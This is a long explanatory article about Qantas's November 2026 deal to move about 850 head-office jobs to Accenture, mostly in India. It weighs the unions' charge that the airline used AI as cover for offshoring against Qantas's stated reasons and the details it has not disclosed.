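# The Qantas job cuts of November 2026 and the charge of "AI washing"

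## Who is involved in the Qantas dispute, and what does "AI washing" mean?

On 10 November 2026 the Australian airline Qantas announced that an outsourcing deal with the consulting firm Accenture would affect about 850 of its corporate jobs, with most of the work going to India. Its chief executive, Vanessa Hudson, cited the speed of change in artificial intelligence (AI). Unions replied that Qantas was using AI as an excuse for sending work overseas, and a senator and a business professor expressed similar doubts. The practice they suspect is usually called "AI washing".

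### The parties

Qantas is Australia's flag carrier and largest airline, and the group includes the budget carrier Jetstar. It has about 28,000 staff in Australia, so the 850 jobs are roughly 3% of the total, according to Xinhua's *Qantas says 850 jobs to be affected by outsourcing deal* (2026). The deal affects head office more than that percentage suggests, because the 28,000 include pilots and cabin crew, whose jobs are probably safe, while the 850 all work in corporate services, the office functions that support the business. Finance, procurement, human resources and marketing will change first, as Information Age's *Qantas to axe 850 jobs in AI overhaul* (2026) reported.

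Accenture is a global consulting and technology company. Large firms pay it to run parts of their back office, often from cheaper countries, and to install new software, including AI. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people*, credited it with a "pivotal role" in American companies' adoption of AI. At the time, Accenture was also reorganising its own workforce around AI, at a cost of up to $865 million. Its Australian clients include the supermarket chain Coles and the telecommunications company Telstra, with which it has a seven-year joint venture worth A$700 million, according to Maguire (2026), in *Qantas, Coles turn to Accenture for AI push and offshore jobs*. Accenture sells both staff in India and automation, and Qantas is buying them in one deal, so it is hard for an outsider to tell which of the two the airline mainly wanted.

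The Australian Services Union (ASU), which represents the affected staff, accused Qantas of "using AI to launder their cuts to Australian jobs", according to the Reuters report *Australian companies face ‘AI washing’ claims after wave of job cuts, offshoring* (Jose and Chen, 2026). The union's assistant national secretary, Scott Cowen, expected more such cost cutting if other Australian companies kept copying the tactic. Melissa Donnelly, secretary of the national union federation, the Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), was a little more careful and spoke of "the risk of companies using AI simply as a cover".

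Both bodies would very likely oppose this deal even if nobody had mentioned AI. In The New Daily's *Union slams 'chilling' Qantas decision to cut 850 jobs* (2026), Angus McFarland, who leads the ASU in New South Wales, called it "absolutely outrageous" that Qantas was sending jobs and skills overseas. When Qantas said in August 2020 that it would outsource its ground handling and cut 2,500 jobs, the ACTU (2020) called the news "nothing short of devastating". Union anger is therefore poor evidence about what caused the cuts.

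Two of the critics are not parties to the workplace dispute. Barbara Pocock, a senator for the Australian Greens, said it was concerning to see big companies "engaging in 'AI washing'". Uri Gal, a professor at the University of Sydney Business School, told Reuters that announcing job cuts to save money invites criticism, while the same cuts can look innovative as part of an "AI transformation". That gives companies a motive for AI washing, but it doesn't show that Qantas acted on it.

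### Outsourcing, offshoring, automation and redundancy

In much of the argument, people use four words interchangeably even though they mean different things. For example, a clerk at Qantas's head office in Sydney might pay supplier invoices. When a catering company sends a bill, the clerk checks it against the original order, charges it to the right budget and releases the money.

Outsourcing means that Qantas pays another company to do the work, which can stay in Australia. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Qantas in the High Court* deals with an earlier example, Qantas's decision to outsource baggage handling at 10 Australian airports. That work could hardly have moved abroad, because bags have to be loaded where the plane is.

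Offshoring means moving work to another country, whoever does it. Qantas could open its own office in India and hire invoice clerks there without using an outside company. National Australia Bank seems to have taken this route. In May 2026 it said it would hire another 1,000 staff at offices in Vietnam and India, according to The Nightly's *Hundreds of Qantas jobs bound for India as outsourcing talks begin*.

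Under automation, software reads the bill, matches it to the order and queues the payment. It sends a person only the bills that don't match. You can tell automation from the other two by counting clerks across both companies and both countries. If Qantas cuts ten clerks and Accenture adds ten, nothing has been automated yet.

Redundancy means that the clerk's job ends because the employer no longer needs its own staff to do it. Outsourcing, offshoring and automation are changes to how the invoices are processed, and all three can lead to redundancy. Qantas may still find the clerk another role in the group, which is called redeployment. So "850 jobs affected" could mean fewer than 850 dismissals, and Hudson told staff that the company had not yet determined individual outcomes.

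The Accenture deal is outsourcing from the start and, for most of the work, offshoring too. The automation comes afterwards.

### The two meanings of "AI washing"

"AI washing" is modelled on "greenwashing", a word from the 1980s for exaggerating how much a company does for the environment. At first it meant exaggerating the AI in a product or a business. According to TechSpot, the early targets were vendors who sold products as "AI-powered" with no meaningful machine learning behind them.

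American securities regulators have brought cases over AI washing in this older sense. In March 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission settled charges against two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia, a Toronto firm, had publicly claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used machine learning on its clients' data to help pick investments. The SEC (2024) found that it lacked this capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, had falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000, without admitting or denying the findings. "Such AI washing hurts investors," said Gary Gensler, who then chaired the commission. Three months later the SEC charged the founder of a defunct AI recruitment start-up. Foley & Lardner's *Don’t Buy The Buzzwords* groups that case with the earlier two.

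According to Built In's *Did AI Really Take Your Job, or Is it ‘AI Washing’?*, the term now covers companies that disingenuously blame AI for job cuts and other unpopular decisions. In both the older and newer senses, a company overstates AI's role, but the newer charge is much harder to prove. An investigator could check whether Delphia had the machine learning it advertised. Proving that a company AI-washed a layoff, by contrast, requires knowing why it cut the jobs, and so what it would have done without AI, because even a company that uses excellent AI every day could have cut them for other reasons.

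The newer use was in circulation by early February 2026 and spread fast, largely through the market research firm Forrester. Forrester wrote that many companies announcing AI-related layoffs had no "mature, vetted AI applications" ready to take over the work, and defined AI washing as "attributing financially motivated cuts to future AI implementation". PYMNTS's *AI Layoff News Sparks ‘AI Washing’ Worries* repeated that definition from the New York Times. On 10 February an article in Fortune (2026) took up the term. Nine days later another article in Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, had confirmed that the practice exists. In the same article, Martha Gimbel of the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, said companies were blaming AI for weak margins and revenue that came from mishandling cautious consumers and geopolitical tension.

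At the end of February Jack Dorsey, who runs the American payments company Block, cut 4,000 jobs, or 40% of the workforce. Dorsey insisted that the business was strong and that new "intelligence tools" had made smaller teams possible. LeadDev reported that many technology insiders and former Block employees thought the cuts looked like AI washing. By November the phrase was in use in Australia. Gimbel had in mind companies hiding a bad year, but Jose and Chen, defining the term for Reuters readers two days after the Qantas announcement, gave the example of a company that might be hiding a shift of jobs offshore.

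The Fortune article of 10 February used the newer meaning to cover two practices. In the first, a company cuts jobs for some other reason and uses AI as the justification. In the second, it cuts jobs too early because it expects AI to make it more efficient. Only the first misstates the motive. A manager who lets ten clerks go in the honest belief that software will pay the invoices next year may be reckless, but has told the truth about why they lost their jobs. It is better to reserve "AI washing" for attributing job cuts to AI when the main cause is something else. People who use the wider sense will find many more cases, and some of the disagreement about individual companies is only about the word.

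The older meaning is still in use, and both meanings can apply to the same announcement, because a company that tells investors AI has replaced its staff is also making a claim about how good its AI is. David Shargel of the law firm Bracewell (2026) warned that companies could face "serious repercussions" if financial regulators think such statements have misled shareholders. Companies don't have to mention AI when they cut jobs. The Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML cut 1,700 jobs in January 2026 while reporting strong results, and its finance chief spoke only of removing layers of management and letting engineers get on with their work, according to Quartz.

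### What a company can mean by saying AI is behind a job cut

"We are cutting these jobs because of AI" can mean any of three things, and evidence that disproves one may not affect the others.

The simplest claim is that AI now does the work. For example, software already pays most of the invoices, and the clerk has little left to do. Dorsey's account of Block comes close to this. If the claim is true, the company should be able to support it easily by showing that the system was running before the cuts and how many invoices it processes without a person's help. Shargel thinks employees tend to know how much their employer uses AI, so they will notice if the company blames a technology that was never used in their work. The strongest evidence against the claim is that other people have taken over the same tasks. Gal raised this point about Qantas, asking why the work first has to go to another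 group of employees if AI is making the jobs redundant.

Qantas and the ASU have already disagreed about whether AI was behind job cuts. In February 2026 the airline cut 30 roles at its head office in the Sydney suburb of Mascot. The union said it had heard that AI would replace them. Qantas denied this and said it was simplifying its management structure (Croft, 2026, *Qantas denies replacing head office jobs with AI*). Nine months later, Qantas was talking about AI and the union was sceptical. Assessing either side's description requires checking who, or what, does the work after the cuts.

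A company may instead mean that it expects AI to do the work later. Qantas says automation and AI will further transform the services it is handing to Accenture "over time". Gal's question is a weaker objection to this kind of claim, since people in India could process the invoices while somebody builds the software. Forrester's point about missing applications is weaker too, since nobody expects a finished system on the day of the announcement. But almost any company can easily claim to expect this. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and labour at the Brookings Institution, describes layoffs made in anticipation of AI as a strategic signal to markets, according to TechSpot.

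Paperwork from before the decision would support the claim, such as a list of tasks to automate, with dates and a budget, or a trial of the software on Qantas's own invoices. A contract under which Accenture's fees fall as the software takes over would be stronger evidence, because someone would then have a financial stake in the forecast. If the head count in India is still flat after a few years and the volume of work has not changed, the automation did not arrive, though that alone would not prove that the forecast was insincere. The most damaging evidence would be a business case in which lower wages cover the whole cost of the deal, because Qantas could then have signed it to save on wages even if it sincerely expected automation.

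The loosest of the three claims is that rivals' use of AI forces the company to reorganise. Hudson relied on it in an email to staff, writing that "leading organisations" around the world were well advanced in using AI to transform how they work, and that "standing still is not an option for us". The claim could be true even if Qantas never used AI to process invoices. It requires only that competitors have become cheaper or better by using AI, and that Qantas has to find savings to keep up. To support it, the company would need to name the competitors, show that their advantage came from AI rather than, say, cheaper fuel or newer planes, and show that its managers were considering that gap when they chose this deal.

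Without such detail, the claim is hard to distinguish from one about ordinary competition, which can put pressure on a company without AI. When the supermarket chain Woolworths said in June 2026 that hundreds of finance, human resources and IT jobs would move to Asia, it cited the "rapid expansion of international players" in its market, The Nightly reported.

Hudson also gave an ordinary reason of that kind in her email. She wrote that the changes were about modernising technology and "becoming more efficient", so that Qantas could keep investing in its customers and staff. Qantas was therefore open about wanting efficiency, and the charge of AI washing depends on which of its stated reasons was the main one.

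## What did Qantas announce, and how did the plan come about?

Qantas gave one executive responsibility for both AI and reorganisation almost a year before the Accenture deal. In December 2025 the airline told staff that Rachel Yangoyan, who had run its regional arm, would become chief technology, AI and transformation officer, according to iTnews' *Qantas changes its tech leadership*. Yangoyan took charge of the group's IT, its data and its AI strategy, as well as "enterprise technology-driven transformation programs". In a corporate job title, "transformation" usually means changing how people work, often to reduce the number of staff the company needs. The appointment got little attention outside Qantas until the airline restructured its head office, apparently in the restructure that cut 30 jobs in February 2026.

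### From the AI strategy to Project iQ

In May 2026 Hudson spoke at an investor conference run by the investment bank Macquarie. People Matters' *Qantas in talks with Accenture* quoted the main remarks on AI. "I don't put limits in terms of the way we're thinking about AI," Hudson said, adding that it was not "the right thing to only think about the value that AI can give" in terms of headcount reduction.

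Hudson was telling investors that AI could do more for Qantas than reduce the number of staff. The word "only" implies that cutting staff was one of its possible uses, so the remark gave people at head office no reason to feel safe. It also concerned jobs that AI might make unnecessary. Moving jobs to a contractor in another country is a separate issue, which came up in public three months later.

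In early August The Australian Financial Review, a business daily, reported that Qantas was in "advanced discussions" with Accenture about outsourcing up to 1,000 jobs to India. The jobs were in marketing, finance, human resources and other back-office functions, and Qantas called the plan Project iQ internally, as Information Age recounted. Accenture would use its AI expertise to reform the head office, and Qantas could then hire more people to deal with customers.

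The Nightly described Project iQ as Yangoyan's project to cut costs and bring more AI into the airline. The national news agency, AAP, summarised the Review's report in much the same way in *Coles to offshore hundreds of jobs in Accenture deal*. It was therefore public in August that Project iQ was partly meant to save money. But neither outlet attributed that description to a named person at Qantas, so it is weaker evidence of motive than a board paper or a remark by Yangoyan would be.

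Qantas's own account in August did not mention the savings. A spokesperson said that, "like all organisations", Qantas had been looking for ways to speed up its use of technology and AI so that it could modernise and improve things for its customers and staff. It was in early talks with Accenture but had not signed a formal agreement or decided anything, Nelson (2026) reported in *‘No decisions have been made’ on offshoring, Qantas says*.

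Information Age treated this as a denial that Qantas was even considering the outsourcing, but Qantas's words denied much less. A company can truthfully say it has not made a decision while it is negotiating to move 1,000 jobs to India and fully expects to go ahead. The spokesperson did not dispute the number of jobs or the country. The ASU says Qantas had gone further and told it there was no plan to offshore any Australian jobs. The two sides have since argued about what the airline promised.

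The spokesperson also said that Qantas had recently created thousands of Australian jobs in its operations, for example for engineers, pilots and cabin crew, and that thousands more would follow. It was also about to open a technology hub in Adelaide with more than 400 roles. These jobs would not necessarily help staff in the finance department.

The Review's report was largely accurate. About three months later, Qantas signed a deal with Accenture that covered most of the same functions and sent most of the work to India. The deal affects about 850 jobs, within the reported "up to 1,000". Three months is a short time to settle an arrangement of this size from an early stage, so "advanced" was probably a better description of the talks than Qantas's own, though early-stage talks in August could have sped up enough to produce a contract by November.

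### The announcement of 10 November

On the morning of Tuesday 10 November, Qantas released a statement and Hudson emailed all staff, both describing a partnership with Accenture. Accenture will help modernise the Qantas systems, processes and data that customers never see. It will also take over and run some of the airline's corporate services.

Qantas expects the first changes, in finance, procurement, marketing and "people" (its name for human resources), to be in place by mid-2027. Hudson wrote in the email that the rest will follow "over coming years", according to International Business Times' *Qantas to Cut 850 Corporate Jobs and Move Roles Offshore* (2026). Australian Aviation's *Qantas HQ to outsource 850 jobs to Accenture* (2026) reported that the jobs are at the Mascot head office.

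Qantas said about 850 roles were affected. Some press reports used stronger language. *Qantas to slash hundreds of jobs, send roles overseas* (2026), an AAP story in The Queenslander, put the cut at "nearly 1000 jobs" and mentioned "mass redundancies". The latter term was premature, because Qantas had yet to consult staff and unions.

Hudson promised redeployment "where possible, including new roles we're creating in Australia", along with retraining and support. How much this helps depends on which roles Qantas creates. Novaknown's *Qantas Hands 850 Office Jobs to Accenture's Teams in India* (2026) pointed out that the thousands of new jobs Qantas repeatedly mentions are operational, while the ones it is cutting are desk jobs. Someone who negotiates catering contracts can't become a licensed aircraft engineer after a short course. Moving to cabin crew is more realistic, but the working life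 is very different. The Adelaide hub will have office jobs, but it is more than 1,000 kilometres from Mascot and presumably needs mostly technical staff.

The slow timetable may save more people from redundancy than the new roles do. Suppose one in ten people in the affected teams resigned each year and Qantas did not replace them. After three years, about 230 of the 850 jobs would have gone without any redundancies. This would help the first teams less, since they have only until mid-2027.

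The statement was fairly clear that the work would move to Accenture first and that further automation would come later. Qantas said Accenture's services would be "delivered mostly by its teams in India and some in Australia". They would then "in time be transformed further with automation and AI", according to Novaknown, which took the wording from the trade publication Mediaweek. The transfer to Accenture has a date, at least for the first teams, but Qantas gave none for the automation.

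Novaknown concluded that Qantas had signed "an outsourcing deal with an AI clause attached". That seems right about the 850 jobs, at least for the first few years, but it is a little unfair as a description of the whole deal. Accenture is also investing in Qantas's data platforms, the systems that store a company's data and make it available to other software. AI would need that data to do corporate work, so the investment is some evidence that Qantas is preparing for automation. The strength of that evidence depends on the amount invested, which Qantas has not disclosed.

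### The reasons Qantas gave

Hudson and Qantas gave several reasons for the deal, and some of them have little to do with AI.

The most concrete was old software. Hudson wrote that airlines all depend on systems they have accumulated over decades, and that Qantas has "more than 1,000 legacy applications" that nobody designed to work together. A legacy application is old software that a company still depends on but finds hard to change or connect. Having so many is expensive. If the original order is in one application, the supplier's bank details are in another and the budget codes are in a third, the invoice clerk spends part of the day copying information between them. Connecting the applications would save that time even if Qantas never used AI. It would also make AI more useful, because software that pays invoices needs access to the orders and the bank details.

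Hudson could have given this reason ten years ago, and it doesn't explain why the clerk should be in India. Until Accenture fixed the applications, a clerk there would still have to copy the same details between them.

Qantas gave another reason in an internal memo seen by Australian Aviation. It wanted to "simplify" parts of its corporate functions and "reduce duplication". If two teams check the same supplier, for example, one of them can stop, which saves money without AI. Qantas had also talked about simplifying in February, when it cut the 30 head-office jobs and denied that AI was replacing them. By its own account, Qantas can find head-office jobs to cut without AI. But the February cuts were to its management structure, so they are only a rough guide to what it might have done without AI to 850 jobs in finance, procurement and marketing.

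Hudson, the chief executive, also cited a shortage of people with data and AI skills, saying, "We cannot hire at the pace this work needs." Novaknown replied that this was a reason to buy AI expertise, but not to move the procurement team to India. The objection is a good one, because if Qantas lacked people to build AI systems, it could pay Accenture to build them and keep its own procurement staff. Qantas may have got better terms by handing over both kinds of work together, since a contractor with years of guaranteed fees has more reason to invest at the start. But that would be an argument about price, and wouldn't show that a shortage of AI engineers required anyone in procurement to lose a job.

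Hudson said Accenture had already done this work for "other airlines". Novaknown inferred that Qantas was buying a standard outsourcing product rather than a new technology. That goes a bit too far, because it is sensible to want a contractor with experience of airline systems, however new the AI is. But Accenture's earlier work does suggest that it could have run the corporate services without any recent breakthrough.

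The reason that got the most attention was the pace of AI. Hudson said the change under way was "unlike anything businesses have seen in generations", Information Age reported. According to The New Daily, the email said that AI was rapidly changing how businesses operate, what customers expect and how people do their jobs, and that modernising was a "critical next step". Hudson also said Qantas and Accenture would be "fundamentally redesigning" how the work behind the airline gets done.

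In these remarks, Hudson presents AI as the reason Qantas has to change quickly and as something it will apply to the services later. She doesn't claim that AI already does the work of the 850 people, or that it will have taken over that work by mid-2027. She also doesn't link AI to the choice of India. Qantas's stated wish to become "more efficient" explains that choice much more easily, although she doesn't link those two either.

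Much of the coverage linked the cuts to AI more strongly than Hudson had. The New Daily wrote that she had "blamed" the pace of AI for the job cuts. Information Age put "AI overhaul" in its headline. The Australian Financial Review's Chanticleer column was headlined "Qantas just showed you how AI will kill white-collar jobs", though the column described offshoring first and automation later. Someone who read only the headlines could easily have concluded that software was about to replace 850 people.

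Qantas is partly responsible for how journalists covered the cuts. Hudson chose to write about the unprecedented speed of technological change in the same email that told people their jobs were going to a contractor, and any experienced communications department would have predicted the headlines. Still, a charge of AI washing should be based on Qantas's own words, which were more careful than the coverage. The charge has to be that Qantas used talk of AI to make an ordinary outsourcing deal look unavoidable, not that it claimed AI had already replaced these workers.

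### What Qantas has not disclosed

The length of the contract is slightly uncertain. International Business Times reported that Qantas said the partnership would run for seven years, but Xinhua and Makhana Mornings' *Qantas–Accenture partnership puts India at centre of corporate service delivery* (2026) described it only as "multi-year". Seven years is plausible and consistent with that description. However, Accenture's joint venture with Telstra, which was in the news at the same time, is also seven years long, so the two may have been confused. The figure is best treated as unconfirmed until Qantas or Accenture publishes the term.

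The contract's length matters. A two-year contract would give Accenture little time to automate anything, and would be almost entirely about who does the work and where. Seven years is long enough to move the work and then automate it, but also long enough for people in India to do it by hand for several years.

The larger gaps concern money and the future of the jobs:

- **The value of the contract.** Qantas has not said what it will pay Accenture. Telstra's joint venture had a public price of A$700 million, so large Australian companies do sometimes give a figure.
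- **The savings.** Qantas must have an estimate, since it is hard to imagine a board approving a deal like this without one. An estimate that separated lower wages from automation would say more about the motive than anything in Hudson's email.
- **Accenture's upfront investment.** Makhana Mornings reported that the amount is undisclosed. A contractor that pays at the start normally expects to earn the money back through its fees, so the investment may be closer to a loan than a gift.
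- **The split between roles moved and roles automated.** Neither company has said how many of the 850 roles software will replace, International Business Times reported.

Without the split, Qantas's plan to send most of the work to India first and have AI transform it "in time" could mean very different things. Accenture might hire 800 people in India and still employ 750 of them six years later, which would be offshoring with a small amount of automation. Or it might hire 400 and replace most of them with software by 2029. In that case, India would be a temporary step towards automation, and Hudson's emphasis on AI would look much more reasonable.

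Companies often have legitimate reasons to keep such details private. If Qantas published what it pays, Accenture's other customers could use the figure in their own negotiations. Accenture may also not yet know how many of the tasks it can automate, particularly before it has worked with those 1,000 old applications. But Qantas could give a range, or say which tasks it expects to automate first, without revealing the price. It could also set a target for redeployment, which would give staff more information than the promise to redeploy them "where possible".

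### How investors reacted

Qantas shares rose 6.34% to A$9.90 on the day of the announcement, Novaknown reported. Oil prices also fell that day, and airlines are very sensitive to the price of fuel, so the rise may not mean that investors welcomed the job cuts.

A rough calculation suggests that a small fall in the oil price could save Qantas more than the Accenture deal. The Queenslander reported that Qantas expected a fuel bill of A$3.8 billion for the six months to December. A 5% fall in the price of fuel would cut that bill by about A$190 million, ignoring any contracts that fix the price in advance. To match that, the Accenture deal would have to save more than A$220,000 every six months for each of the 850 jobs. Few jobs in finance or human resources can cost nearly that much.

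Investors might still value the outsourcing more highly than this comparison suggests, because staff savings can last for years while oil prices can rise again within a week. Separating the two effects would require comparing Qantas shares with those of other airlines that day, since cheaper oil should have lifted them all.

Even if the Accenture deal caused the whole rise in the share price, that wouldn't show what investors thought about AI. Someone who thought the talk of AI was nonsense could still have bought shares because they expected Qantas to save money by using cheaper staff in India.

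## What do the unions object to, and how has Qantas answered?

The ASU and Qantas had been arguing about head-office jobs for nine months before the Accenture deal. In February 2026 the union fought the 30 job cuts at Mascot. Nelson (2026), in *‘Greedy’ Qantas slammed for bumper profits amid layoffs*, quoted Scott Cowen's description that month of Qantas's approach as "profits first, workers last". In May the union wrote to Hudson about the airline's AI plans, and in August it asked Qantas to rule out sending work to India.

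### The August assurance

The union's most specific complaint is that Qantas broke a commitment not to move Australian jobs offshore. When news of Project iQ came out in early August, Cowen said Qantas had told the union there was "no plan to offshore any Australian jobs". He called this a commitment and said breaking it would be a "deep breach of trust" with the public, The Nightly reported. On the day of the announcement, the union demanded that Qantas "keep its commitment" and explain what had changed, Australian Aviation's *‘Keep your word’* (2026) reported.

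Cowen has described the assurance in more than one way. On 10 November he told Information Age that Qantas "told us directly there was no plan to offshore any jobs". A day later, Novaknown quoted him as saying that there had been "no plan for 1,000 jobs to be offshored". The second version is much weaker, because moving 850 jobs would contradict the first but not a literal reading of the second. Novaknown presented the weaker wording as Cowen's new position, but he seems to have used both at about the same time, so it may have been loose phrasing rather than a retreat.

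Qantas reportedly replied, "We have never given assurances to the union that some jobs wouldn't move offshore," a quote Novaknown credited to the website Aviation A2Z. Qantas is denying that it made a promise about the future, but someone there could still have told the union in August that no plan existed at that time.

Both sides could therefore be telling the truth. A landlord who tells a tenant in August that there is no plan to sell the house, then sells it in November, has broken no promise and may not have lied. But the tenant will feel misled, particularly if the landlord was already talking to a buyer at the time.

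The ASU knew about Accenture's proposal. Cowen said in August that nobody disputed that Qantas was considering it. Nelson reported that the union called the assurance "welcome" while asking Qantas to rule out offshoring up to 1,000 roles. That suggests the ASU knew it didn't yet have a firm promise, although it might have been reassured in private and wanted Qantas to repeat the assurance in public.

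In August, Qantas said publicly that it had made no decisions, a weaker statement than the assurance the union said it had received. If Qantas had been willing to say it had no plan to offshore jobs, that was the obvious time, because it would have answered the newspaper reports. However, the union published its version immediately, and Information Age went further, reporting that Qantas had ruled out cutting jobs as well as offshoring them. Qantas had good reason to correct these accounts if they were wrong, but the August coverage contains no correction. This silence is only weak evidence for the union's account, since denying the promise during negotiations would have signalled to staff that their jobs were at risk.

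The public record shows that the ASU was already claiming to have an assurance three months before the deal, so it didn't invent one afterwards. The record doesn't show who at Qantas gave the assurance, whether they wrote it down, or what the exact words were. It is also a little unclear who received it. Cowen said Qantas told "us", while Australian Aviation wrote that employees had received the assurances. An email or meeting note could settle most of this, but neither side produced one in the coverage of the announcement. Most likely, Qantas said something like "there is no plan" and the union treated it as a commitment. If Qantas's managers had already chosen India by then, the statement was misleading, whatever they meant by "plan".

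In a similar exchange in February, the ASU asked whether the 30 job cuts were the first of several rounds, and Qantas said no further jobs should go as part of the restructure it had announced in December 2025, according to The Sydney Morning Herald's *Qantas and Union at Loggerheads Over Job Security in AI Era* (2026). That may still be accurate, because Qantas can treat the Accenture deal as a separate project. But a finance employee at Mascot would have wanted to know whether their job was safe, whichever project the cuts came from.

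Qantas has not publicly explained what changed between August and November. The simplest explanation is that it finished negotiating. A sudden advance in AI is a poor explanation, since Qantas was already discussing much the same arrangement in August.

### The charge that Qantas is laundering job cuts

The ASU accuses Qantas of using AI to "launder" job cuts, meaning that the airline is presenting ordinary cost cutting as technological progress.

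The main objection is that people will still do the work. Unions argue that lower-paid employees overseas, rather than AI, are replacing Australian staff, Jose and Chen reported. Cowen had made the same argument in August about Coles, which was also sending jobs offshore through Accenture. AAP quoted Cowen as saying, "Cut jobs here, do the same work for less somewhere else." Uri Gal, who does not represent a union, raised much the same point.

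The union also points to Qantas's past. In February Cowen referred to a "documented history of outsourcing and offshoring Australian jobs" and gave the example of freight operations at Western Sydney Airport, which Qantas decided to outsource in 2025. Qantas also outsourced ground handling in 2020, though Cowen didn't mention it. These examples show that Qantas is willing to outsource work for reasons unrelated to AI, which makes the union's suspicion reasonable, but they don't rule out that AI played a part this time.

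Cowen had already warned in May, after Hudson discussed AI at the Macquarie conference, that AI should support staff and not become a "high-tech smokescreen for further job slashing", according to *Union sends 'please explain' letter to Qantas over AI strategy* (Nelson, 2026). But in a letter to Hudson that month, he also wrote that AI at Qantas was "not speculative" and called it "an active program of major workforce change". The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because a smokescreen hides the real cause of job cuts, while AI that is already changing the workforce is one of the causes.

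In February the union had gone further by saying AI had already replaced people. Angus McFarland told The Sydney Morning Herald that members were taken aside, effectively told that AI had replaced their jobs, and given four weeks to find another job. When the newspaper asked which AI tools were responsible, the union would not say. Qantas denied the claim about AI but didn't dispute that other technology had played a role.

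The ASU has blamed AI for one round of cuts and played down AI's role in the next. The union could be right both times, since the jobs and circumstances differ. Its argument that other people will do the same work deserves more weight than its opinion about the cause, because anyone can check that argument against Qantas's statement.

There is also some evidence that Qantas is using AI and not only talking about it. At the Macquarie conference Hudson described a tool that a team of three had built in four weeks. It predicts each day's on-time performance from flight schedules, maintenance records, staff rosters, weather patterns and passengers' connections, and the operations centre and airport teams act on the prediction. Hudson said punctuality had improved by three to four percentage points since the tool was introduced.

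If that is right, Qantas has at least one useful AI system and got it quickly. But the tool helps run flights, so it is weak evidence that AI can take over procurement or human resources. In his reply to Hudson, Cowen accepted that such gains might be real, but argued that Qantas should share them with the workers who deliver the results rather than use them only to reduce headcount.

A related grievance concerns the workplace agreement on pay and conditions that the two sides signed in January 2026. McFarland said that during bargaining in 2025 Qantas had refused "any protections for our members against job losses due to AI". Cowen repeated the complaint in May. If the ASU is right that cheaper labour is the real reason for the cuts, a clause limited to job losses caused by AI might not have covered the 850.

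The ACTU's demand is easier to assess because it doesn't depend on Qantas's motive. Melissa Donnelly said workers "from Qantas to the big banks" deserved transparency and "genuine consultation over decisions" that affect their jobs. A company can owe its staff both even if AI really is the reason for a cut.

Qantas has partly met this demand. It said it would consult affected employees and their unions before deciding individual outcomes, Xinhua reported. Donnelly had asked for more than that. Consultation can affect who stays, who moves to another role and on what terms, but it is much less likely to affect whether the work goes to India, because Qantas had already made the deal with Accenture when it told staff.

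Cowen made the same objection in February, when he accused Qantas of "announcing job cuts first and consulting stakeholders later". Both sides say Qantas told the union about those 30 cuts on the same Wednesday that managers spoke to the staff, and arranged a meeting for the following Monday. Qantas said the meeting was about reducing the impact on affected employees. Consultation at that stage may or may not meet the airline's legal duties, but it gives staff little influence over the decision to cut jobs. Qantas has given its reasons for the Accenture deal but not the figures the unions would need to test them.

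Senator Barbara Pocock has made two rather different criticisms. On 11 November she accused big companies of "AI washing". The newspaper of the Communist Party of Australia (CPA) later reprinted a Greens statement, *Greens slam Qantas job cuts* (2026), in which she says that Labor, the governing party, is doing nothing about "AI-driven job cuts" and that corporations are "hiding behind claims of cost savings" while making large profits.

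The Greens' statement describes nearly the reverse of AI washing, with AI driving the cuts and saving money as the excuse. Pocock may simply object to profitable companies cutting jobs for any reason, which is a coherent political position but doesn't help establish why Qantas cut these jobs.

Much of the statement is about the government. Pocock accuses Labor of being "too busy signing contracts with Accenture" and says the cost of a new website for the Bureau of Meteorology, the national weather service, grew from A$4 million to A$96 million, with Accenture and the consulting firm Deloitte among the contractors. The cost increase is a fair reason to ask whether Accenture will deliver what it has promised Qantas, but it has no bearing on the airline's motive. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, asked about the Qantas cuts, called AI "an enormous opportunity and a major economic issue", according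 to Jose and Chen.

Qantas did not address the concerns about AI washing when Reuters asked for comment. Its spokesperson said only that the airline would continue to consult unions and was focusing on redeployment and support for staff.

This silence is not an admission, since companies often avoid denying an accusation publicly to keep it out of headlines. But Qantas has denied other claims from the same union, including the one about AI in February and, by Novaknown's account, the one about the assurance in November. A spokesperson could deny those in a sentence because they were about what had happened or what someone had said. A convincing answer to the charge of AI washing would need evidence about why Qantas chose the deal.

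### Jobs and skills at a national airline

The ASU also objects to the job losses, whatever the cause. McFarland complained that jobs and skills were going offshore "at our national airline" and said "no Australian benefits from this", The New Daily reported.

The last claim is too strong. Australian law caps foreign ownership of Qantas at 49%, so if the deal saves money, many of the shareholders who gain will be Australian. Passengers might gain too if Qantas spends some of the savings on service, as Hudson says it wants to. But those benefits are uncertain and spread thinly over many people, while a person who loses a job suffers a large loss. Concern about those losses is reasonable even if the total gain is larger.

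Qantas is a private company, so calling it a "national airline" also needs some explanation. The best argument for treating it differently from other companies is that it received A$2.7 billion in public funds at the height of the pandemic, partly to keep its workers employed, according to the Greens' statement. That gives taxpayers some moral claim on how it treats its staff. The claim is weaker six years later, and it applies to anyone Qantas employed then, not only to people in corporate services.

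Part of the argument about skills is that the airline itself could lose experience it needs. In February Cowen said, "You cannot automate the decades of experience that our members bring." An invoice clerk who has handled catering bills for 15 years might know, for example, which supplier tends to charge twice when a flight is late. If nobody has written that down, Accenture's team could miss it, and so could any software that later replaces the team. This risk is greatest during the handover, and it gives Qantas a reason to keep some experienced people longer than the contract requires.

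Cowen also linked the loss of local expertise to "service chaos and delays". This is less convincing for the jobs in the Accenture deal than for the February cuts, which included roles in freight, crew support and airport services, where a mistake can quickly delay a flight. Marketing mistakes usually don't delay flights. Poor work in procurement or human resources could eventually affect passengers, for instance if Qantas paid a parts supplier late, but much less directly.

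The union's concern about skills extends beyond Qantas. "If they can get away with it, anyone can," McFarland said. If many large employers send their junior finance and procurement work abroad, fewer Australians will learn those jobs, and companies may later struggle to find experienced managers. One deal affecting 850 people can't cause such a shortage alone, so McFarland's point depends on how many other companies follow.

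It is also unclear how many head-office jobs Qantas had already cut. Cowen said in May that the airline had removed 400 that year, but the public dispute in February concerned 30. He may have been counting vacancies or other rounds of cuts, but Nelson's report includes no breakdown and no reply from Qantas. If the union's figure of 400 is right, the Accenture deal would bring the total to about 1,250.

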